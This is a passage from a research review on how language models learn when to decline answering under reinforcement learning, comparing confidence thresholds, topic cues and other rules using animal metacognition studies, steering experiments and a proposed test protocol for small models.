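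The note nevertheless describes silence as optimal under the reward. It compares silence with the +10 for a correct answer and the heavy penalties for long wrong ones, but leaves out the small positive rewards in between. Cervelet also argues that language models make things up because their training punishes refusals more than confident falsehoods, but its own reward does the same for one-character answers.

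One possible explanation for the model's 243 empty strings is that it learned early in training to avoid long wrong outputs but hadn't yet learned that a short guess was better still. Suppose it first makes four attempts at a character: three wrong strings of 20, 40 and 100 characters, and one empty string. If the penalty is one point per character and an empty string scores −2, the average reward is −40.5, and the empty string scores 38.5 points above it. Later, the model might make three single-character guesses that are wrong but of the right type, and return one empty string. The average is then 1, and the empty string scores three points below it.

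Training would thus push the model strongly towards empty strings at first and only weakly away from them afterwards, and 200 steps may have been too few to undo the early push. This explanation is untested. If it is right, empty strings should become rarer with further training. The explanation also depends on the algorithm, because dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove most of the difference in strength between the two pushes.

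The short attempts are just as hard to interpret. The note's summary describes them as answers of the right type about which the model is uncertain, but its results section describes them as containing the correct first character. If the results section is right, the model had already given the full answer, would have earned 10 points by stopping there, and made the answer wrong by writing more. Failure to stop explains this at least as well as uncertainty does, and the reward gave an uncertain model no reason to add characters. The three zones resemble the best policy under a reward that creates two thresholds, with hedging between them, but this reward creates neither threshold.

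Cervelet acknowledges many of the experiment's limits. The result comes from a single run with one seed, and nobody has replicated it. The project didn't train beyond 200 steps, try another task, compare the model with one that had skipped a special "burst" of pretraining, or measure the model's internal confidence. Cervelet also concedes that calling the behaviour pure metacognition would oversell it.

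A companion note, Cervelet (2026), has similar strengths and weaknesses. After one unusually difficult batch of training data, Thalamus's internal activation jumped from 12% to 95%, then took about 100 steps to fall back to 22%. The note compares the jump with a burst of noradrenaline in a mammal's brain. But the developers had built in a rule that raises activation when the training loss rises and otherwise lets it decay, so the resemblance doesn't show that anything more complicated than this rule was involved.

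### The same problem in animal research

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, for example by recognising that one has forgotten something. Cervelet calls its result compatible with metacognition and cites two works on animals. It describes one of them, a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Robert Hampton, as a study of rats, but Hampton studied rhesus monkeys.

Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes a memory test in which monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set. Before seeing the set, a monkey could accept the test and win a favourite food if it chose correctly, or decline and receive a less desirable food for certain. On some trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had to. They also declined more often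 after longer delays, and nearly always declined when the experimenter had shown no image.

The other work, *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (Smith, Shields and Washburn, 2004), reviews experiments in which humans, monkeys and a dolphin could decline difficult trials. The note dates it to 2003, the year of the journal volume. Smith and colleagues argue that simple reactions to the stimuli can't explain the results, and that the animals make higher-level decisions much as humans do. They leave open whether animals also have a conscious feeling of uncertainty.

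The dolphin experiment shows why others disagreed. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and hear an easy tone instead. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest to tell apart from the 2,100 Hz tone. This pattern looks like a response to uncertainty, but an animal could also learn it by remembering only how often each paddle had led to a reward after each tone. Pitch would then play the same role as the football topic in the example above.

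Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argues that simple reinforcement learning explains monkeys' "uncertain" responses. Couchman and colleagues had shown in 2010 that monkeys avoid the hardest trials even without feedback after each one, which seemed to count against such explanations.

Hampton distinguishes four mechanisms that could make an animal decline the right trials. The counterparts in the last column are this report's own analogies.

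| Mechanism | In an animal | Possible counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue | It avoids stimuli that have seldom brought a reward | It declines questions on certain topics |
| Behavioural cue | It declines after hesitating for a long time | It declines when its written reasoning becomes long |
| Response competition | It declines because no answer attracts it strongly | It declines because no single answer is likely |
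| Introspection | It detects that its memory is weak | It estimates its chance of being right and applies a threshold |

Response competition could be especially easy for a language model to learn. Suppose "I don't know" always has a weight of 1, and the model turns weights into probabilities by dividing each by the total. If the player "Weghorst" has a weight of 9 and every other player has 0, the model names him 90% of the time. If ten players have a weight of 0.1 each, the model names each of them 5% of the time and says "I don't know" 50% of the time. The model therefore declines much more often when it lacks an answer, even though it never compares a confidence estimate with a threshold.

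Hampton concludes that any of the four mechanisms could explain the dolphin's behaviour. But in his own experiment, the monkeys saw new images every day and had to decide before the test appeared, so neither familiar stimuli nor competition between responses can explain their choices. He therefore tentatively accepts introspection as the most likely explanation. He is less convinced by Foote and Crystal's 2007 rat study because they never tested the animals with new stimuli. Hampton (2019) later wrote that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of this ability appears to rest on introspection.

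The field has since moved further in that direction. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes, and that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results. The evidence on capuchin monkeys is still unclear. Other explanations remain possible, for example that an animal reacts to risk or anxiety without knowing that it is uncertain.

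This rests on a distinction Subias and colleagues take from the psychologist Josef Perner, between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A language model that spreads its probability over ten footballers is in a state of uncertainty, whether or not any part of it represents that fact.

Subias and colleagues also caution against dismissing every response to an external cue, since humans may use such cues to judge their own knowledge. Someone who has failed many chemistry questions may sensibly decline the next one because it is about chemistry. Hampton calls this a public mechanism, because an observer with the same information could predict the person's success just as well. A private mechanism uses information that only the person has, such as whether a particular memory comes to mind.

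Thalamus doesn't yet meet even Hampton's broad definition of metacognition, which allows public mechanisms but requires evidence that the subject declines the questions it would tend to get wrong. Cervelet presumes that the 243 empty strings came from characters the model didn't know, but it didn't test what the model would have answered. Silence can also hide correct answers, as it did in Che and colleagues' collapsed models. The incentives differ too, since Hampton's monkeys received food for declining, while Thalamus lost two points for it and could have gained at least one by guessing.

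### Why the reward leaves the reasoning open

A reward can favor some decision rules over others even when their output mixes are identical. In the example with 1,000 questions, the threshold earns an average of 0.40 and the fixed chance only 0.05, so the reward pushes training toward a more selective rule than the fixed chance. But the topic cue also earns 0.40. The reward depends on the question and the output, not on the computation that connects them, so two rules that give the same outputs to every training question earn the same reward. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because it depends only on output probabilities.

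What the model starts with may then decide which rule it learns. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. It treats a language model as a mixture of three patterns of reasoning. One usually fails at the training task, and the other two succeed equally often but behave differently in new situations. The training update for each pattern is proportional to

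probability of the pattern × advantage of the pattern

The two successful patterns have the same advantage, so the more common one receives the larger update and its lead grows.

The same equations apply to the threshold and the topic cue. Suppose a model initially uses the threshold 20% of the time, the topic cue 10% of the time and a useless rule the remaining 70%. The threshold and the topic cue each earn 1 point, and the useless rule earns 0. By the time the useless rule has fallen to 1%, the threshold has risen to 92.5% and the topic cue has fallen to 6.5%. If the two starting shares are swapped, the topic cue rises to 92.5% and the threshold falls to 6.5%.

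The two runs would have identical reward curves and output mixes throughout. But on an easy football question, the first model would answer about 93% of the time, while the second would decline about as often.

Chance during sampling can change what a model learns, just as a different starting point can. When Geodesic simulated training with small samples and two equally rewarded actions that began equally likely, some runs came to favor one action and some the other, depending on which had come up more often in the early samples. Several training runs could therefore produce models that decline about equally often but have learned different rules. Repeating the Thalamus run with new seeds would show whether the proportions are stable, but it would not show what produces them.

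Geodesic stresses that its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way. Each simulated pattern has its own parameter, whereas the rules in a real model share parameters, and some may be easier to learn than others. For instance, a topic is visible in the question, while a useful confidence estimate requires information about what the model knows. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support. According to Geodesic, they used supervised training to build mixtures of behaviours into language models, then found similar dynamics under reinforcement learning. But they built those mixtures deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show which rules small models learn when ordinary training teaches them to decline.

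## Tests that can identify the decision rule

A confidence threshold, a topic cue and a fixed chance of declining can all produce the same proportions of answers, hedges and refusals. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something that affects only one of them, or measure confidence separately from the decision to decline. The most thorough attempts have used large models.

### Measuring confidence before the model can decline

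Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked each model the same 1,000 SimpleQA questions twice, with four possible answers per question. The first time, the model had to pick one. Its confidence was the probability it gave to that answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The second time, a fifth option let it decline. Since the model couldn't decline the first time, the decision to decline can't have influenced that measure of confidence.

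GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly in the first phase and declined 56.6% in the second. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt warned that some might not and advised caution.

The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how confidence and other factors affect the probability of declining. The other factors were the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options reordered), how closely the question matched Wikipedia text, and ten numbers summarizing its wording and subject. When all factors were put on a common scale, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other.

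This result rules out a fixed chance of declining, which would not depend on confidence. GPT-4o had to reply with a single number, so avoiding long outputs can't explain its choices either. The evidence against a topic cue is weaker. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions, so they could easily miss a narrow cue, such as a question being about an obscure award. Topic and confidence also overlap, because a model that has learned little chemistry will be unsure about most chemistry questions.

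On the fitted curve, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. The curve slopes gently: by their estimate of its steepness, the model would still decline about 27% of questions at 97% confidence and answer about 27% at 57%. With a sharp cutoff at 77%, more than 77% of its answers should have been right, but only 69.1% were. The threshold's exact level is also uncertain, because the published coefficients give 77% when the regression includes all the factors but 56% when it includes only confidence.

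Confidence also predicted declining in Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. Their conclusion therefore covers models that decline fairly often when given the option. It may not hold for a model that has almost stopped declining, as many small models do after training that rewards only correct answers.

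### Changing the model's internal activations

A factor that predicts a decision doesn't necessarily cause it. Liu and colleagues' probes, for example, could often detect that a problem was unanswerable even when the model went on to answer it. To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly, a technique called steering.

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could have declined. On 25 of these, the chosen answer was far more probable than the decline option, and on another 25 it was only slightly more probable. They subtracted the average activations on the second set from those on the first to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations during a new question should make Gemma act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

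Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of 500 new questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on declining passes through each of two quantities, the confidence shift and the rule shift. The confidence shift is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the decline option's probability. The rule shift is how much more or less often the model declines at the same level of confidence. To estimate the effect through each quantity, they multiplied steering's effect on that quantity by the quantity's effect on declining. In total, each unit of steering lowered the log-odds of declining by 0.82.

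| Path | Effect of steering on the quantity | Effect of the quantity on declining | Product | Relative to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Rule shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |
| Neither | – | – | −0.32 | 39% |

The products come from unrounded values. Effects in a logistic regression don't simply add together, so the percentages total more than 100% and show only which path is larger.

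The 67% is weaker evidence for a confidence threshold than it appears. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it declined exactly when the decline option was more probable than every answer. The confidence shift measures the change in the gap between the decline option and the most probable answer. Any intervention that changed whether Gemma declined would therefore count as a confidence shift, even if it only made the model less likely to output the number 5, which stood for declining.

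Similarly, the steering direction may contain a general inclination to answer as well as confidence. The researchers built it from trials in which the model could already decline, and selected those trials partly by the probability of declining. They did this because steering usually works best with activations from the setting where it will be applied. The experiment shows that this direction controls declining in Gemma, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

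### Stating a threshold in the prompt

In the last phase, the prompt told each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise ask for help. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. The threshold and first-phase confidence had almost equal effects. These results rule out a decision rule that doesn't depend on the threshold in the instruction. They also rule out one that only increases random declines as the threshold rises, because first-phase confidence would then make no difference.

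However, GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it should have switched from answering to declining at a stated threshold of 80%, but it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. It weighted its own confidence 1.8 times as heavily as the stated threshold, compared with 0.66 times for Gemma. Gemma also barely reacted to the original prompt. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most non-answers at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result depends heavily on the wording.

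This phase also shows why confidence has to be measured first. When the researchers used probabilities from the last phase itself, confidence predicted declining almost perfectly and the stated threshold seemed to matter little, because those probabilities already reflected the instruction.

### Stated confidence and readiness to answer

Asking a model how confident it is would be simpler, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence tracks whether it stands by its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. In the study, eight large models first answered questions and rated their confidence, without knowing that they could later decline. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

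The main measure takes random pairs of answers and gives the probability that the model was more confident in an answer it kept than in one it withdrew, or in a correct answer than in a wrong one. Chance is 0.5 in both cases. On average, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher at predicting whether the model would keep an answer than at predicting whether the answer was correct. Confidence calculated from answer probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

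Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right. If a model declines whenever that estimate is below a threshold, the estimate will predict the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only at about chance, with a score of 0.49.

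Stated confidence therefore seems to include how readily a model commits to an answer, which is partly separate from the evidence for that answer. An experiment that uses stated confidence to explain why a model declines may be partly circular, because it would be using the model's tendency to decline to predict whether it declines.

Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before it was told that it could withdraw the answer. These probes scored 0.94 for predicting whether it would withdraw the answer and 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Probes on its activations at the end of the question, before it answered, scored only 0.68 for predicting withdrawal. The topic is already evident at the end of the question, so the large gain after answering is evidence against a rule based on topic alone. However, the rule for withdrawing an answer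 may differ from the rule for declining to give one.

This experiment also avoids one weakness of the earlier steering test, because it took its directions from the stage that did not mention declining. Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence still made it decline more often after the component shared with answer probabilities was removed. Steering along the part specific to answer probabilities also increased declining. Both kinds of confidence therefore appear to affect whether this model declines.

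### Changing the penalty for errors

A model that maximizes its expected score should raise its threshold for answering when the penalty for errors increases. In 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by stating the penalty in prompts to 11 frontier models and, separately, to a small model they had not yet trained with error penalties. They also trained another small model with a penalty that varied from question to question.

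| Model and test | Change in stated penalty | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, medical questions (MedQA) | None to 100 | 0% throughout |
| GPT-4o, graduate-level science (GPQA) | None to 100 | 4.9% to 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, graduate-level science (GPQA) | None to 100 | 1.6% to 10.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical questions (MedMCQA) | 1 to 5 | 6.6% to 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B trained with varying penalties, mathematics | 0 to 10 | Up by 8 points |

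At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. The models' accuracy on the science questions was only 24% to 74%, so a well-calibrated model following this rule would have declined nearly all of them. Even GPT-4o, whose behavior changed most with the penalty, declined only a fifth. The small Qwen model answered about half of its medical questions correctly, so it should have declined far more of them at a penalty of 5 than at 1, but its non-answer rate fell slightly as the penalty rose.

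These results rule out a confidence threshold that adjusts correctly to the stated penalty. A model could still be applying a fixed threshold it learned in training, whatever the prompt says, or it could be responding to a topic cue. Either rule would produce the same lack of reaction to the stated penalty, so that result doesn't distinguish between them.

Qwen3.5-4B responded only weakly to penalties stated in the prompt, even after training with them. In that training, each problem's prompt stated a randomly drawn penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The model's non-answer rate rose by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately at each penalty. If a model's behavior doesn't depend on the stated penalty, its average reward is the same as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values. The researchers trained another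 model at that fixed penalty, and it did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. They suggest that much of the variation acted as noise during training and that the model settled near the best policy for the average penalty.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment by Wu and colleagues, where reinforcement learning didn't teach models to respond to a threshold stated in the prompt. It also reviews several tests of finished models. In *I-CALM*, by Zong and colleagues, selective answering depended far more on the reward for declining than on the penalty for errors. Raising either one raises the confidence a model needs for answering to have a higher expected score than declining, so a model that compared expected scores correctly would react to both.

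A model can have useful information about its chances of being right and still not adjust its decisions to the penalty for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests models under changing error penalties without further training. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models' non-answer rates stayed nearly flat, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards would have improved their scores. The same paper reviews another experiment, in which frontier models declined more often as the penalty rose and made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

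Newer models still differ in how readily they decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, changing the answer options instead of the penalty. When the correct answer was included, the non-answer rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 points on average, and the change was statistically significant in just two models.

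If a model knows the correct answer, removing it should sharply lower the model's confidence in the best remaining option. The small increase in non-answers therefore suggests that something other than confidence determined most of them, such as the subject or the way the question was asked. But if a model didn't know the answer, removing it would hardly change its confidence, so this test works best on questions that the model has already answered correctly.

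### Evidence from small models

For small models, the evidence is more limited. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with an error penalty of 1, and it usually declined to answer 2,020 of the 4,183 medical test questions. The version trained without a penalty got 37.6% of those questions right, compared with 50.1% of the full set. If the penalized model had declined at random, the first figure would have been close to 50%, so the experiment rules out a rule that declines every question with the same probability. The model could still be using the topic to decide when to decline, because some medical subjects may be harder for it than others.

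Bottman and Oblomkov came closer to testing a confidence threshold. Before training Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, they sampled eight answers to each of 2,000 problems and recorded how often the model was right. Under low penalties, the trained model still answered most of the problems whose initial success rate was below the threshold. At a penalty of about 9, it declined even problems it had always solved.

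A threshold applied to each problem's initial success rate can't explain either result. Improvement during training might explain the first, because the model may have learned to solve problems it used to fail, but it can't explain the second. The second fits better with a general shift towards declining, which the researchers also found on their logic task.

### A protocol for a small model

None of these experiments followed a small model through reinforcement fine-tuning while both measuring its confidence in advance and intervening on its internals. A model of 1 to 3 billion parameters would be enough for a study that did both.

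Before training, the researchers would block non-answers and sample 64 answers to each test question. The share of correct answers gives the model's success rate, and the probability of its most common answer gives a second measure of confidence. They could also ask the model to state its confidence, but should analyse those ratings separately because they may partly reflect its readiness to answer.

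The test questions should separate difficulty from topic. For example, the set could contain 250 easy and 250 hard questions about football, and the same numbers about geography, with difficulty defined by the model's own success rate. Half of each group should need several steps of reasoning, so that length varies too. A smaller set should cover success rates between 50% and 90%, where a change in the penalty matters most. In training, most of the hard questions should be about football. A model could then earn almost as much reward by using the topic to decide whether to answer as by using a confidence threshold, and the test would show which rule it had learned.

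Another 100 questions should have many correct answers, such as "Name a player who has scored at a World Cup." A model may spread its probability over dozens of names and still be almost certain to be right. It would answer if it used a confidence threshold, but would often decline under response competition, where a model declines because no single answer is likely.

Researchers should save a checkpoint every few steps and repeat the forced-answer test at each one. Che and colleagues used this method to show that their collapsed models could still give the correct answers when forced to respond. Repeating the test also shows whether a model has started answering a question because it has become more accurate on it.

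Small models react so little to penalties stated in the prompt that researchers should change the training reward instead. Starting from one checkpoint, they could train separate copies with wrong-answer penalties of 1, 2 and 5, which make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, 67% and 83%, respectively. The algorithm should not divide rewards by their standard deviation, since that can hide the size of the penalty. These training runs should be short because further training might change the decision rule.

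The steering direction for the internal intervention should come from forced answers, when the model could not decline. Comparing high-confidence and low-confidence questions on the same topic would keep topic differences from affecting the direction. A second direction would come from comparing football and geography questions at equal confidence, and a random direction of the same size would serve as a control. The wording or label for declining should vary between prompts, so that a direction that only favors one token isn't mistaken for one that represents confidence.

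Each rule predicts a different pattern:

| Rule | Questions the model declines | Penalty raised from 1 to 5 | Push towards low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Hard questions on both topics | Adds questions with a success rate of 50–83% | Adds mainly questions just above the threshold |
| Topic cue | Football questions, including easy ones | Adds whole topics, or nothing | No more effect than a random push, but the topic direction works |
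| Avoiding long outputs | Questions needing several steps, including ones it gets right | Adds the next-longest questions | Little effect unless the reasoning gets longer |
| Fixed chance | The same share of every group | Adds the same share to every group | No more effect than a random push |
| Response competition | Hard questions and those with many correct answers | Adds questions on which no single answer is very likely | Works only if it spreads probability over more answers |
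| Unfinished training | A share that keeps changing at the same penalty | Depends on how far training has got | Depends on the rule it is moving towards |

Researchers should repeat the whole experiment with at least five random seeds and analyse each run separately, since averaging runs that follow different rules would suggest a mixture that no model uses. A single model may also combine rules, for example by applying a confidence threshold but declining football questions 20 percentage points more often than geography questions at the same success rate. With 250 questions in a group, the 95% interval on a non-answer rate near 50% is about 6 points either way, so a 20-point difference would be visible.

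The checkpoints must also include some where the model declines a moderate share of the questions. If it declines almost all or almost none of them, the groups look alike and comparing them can't identify the model's decision rule.
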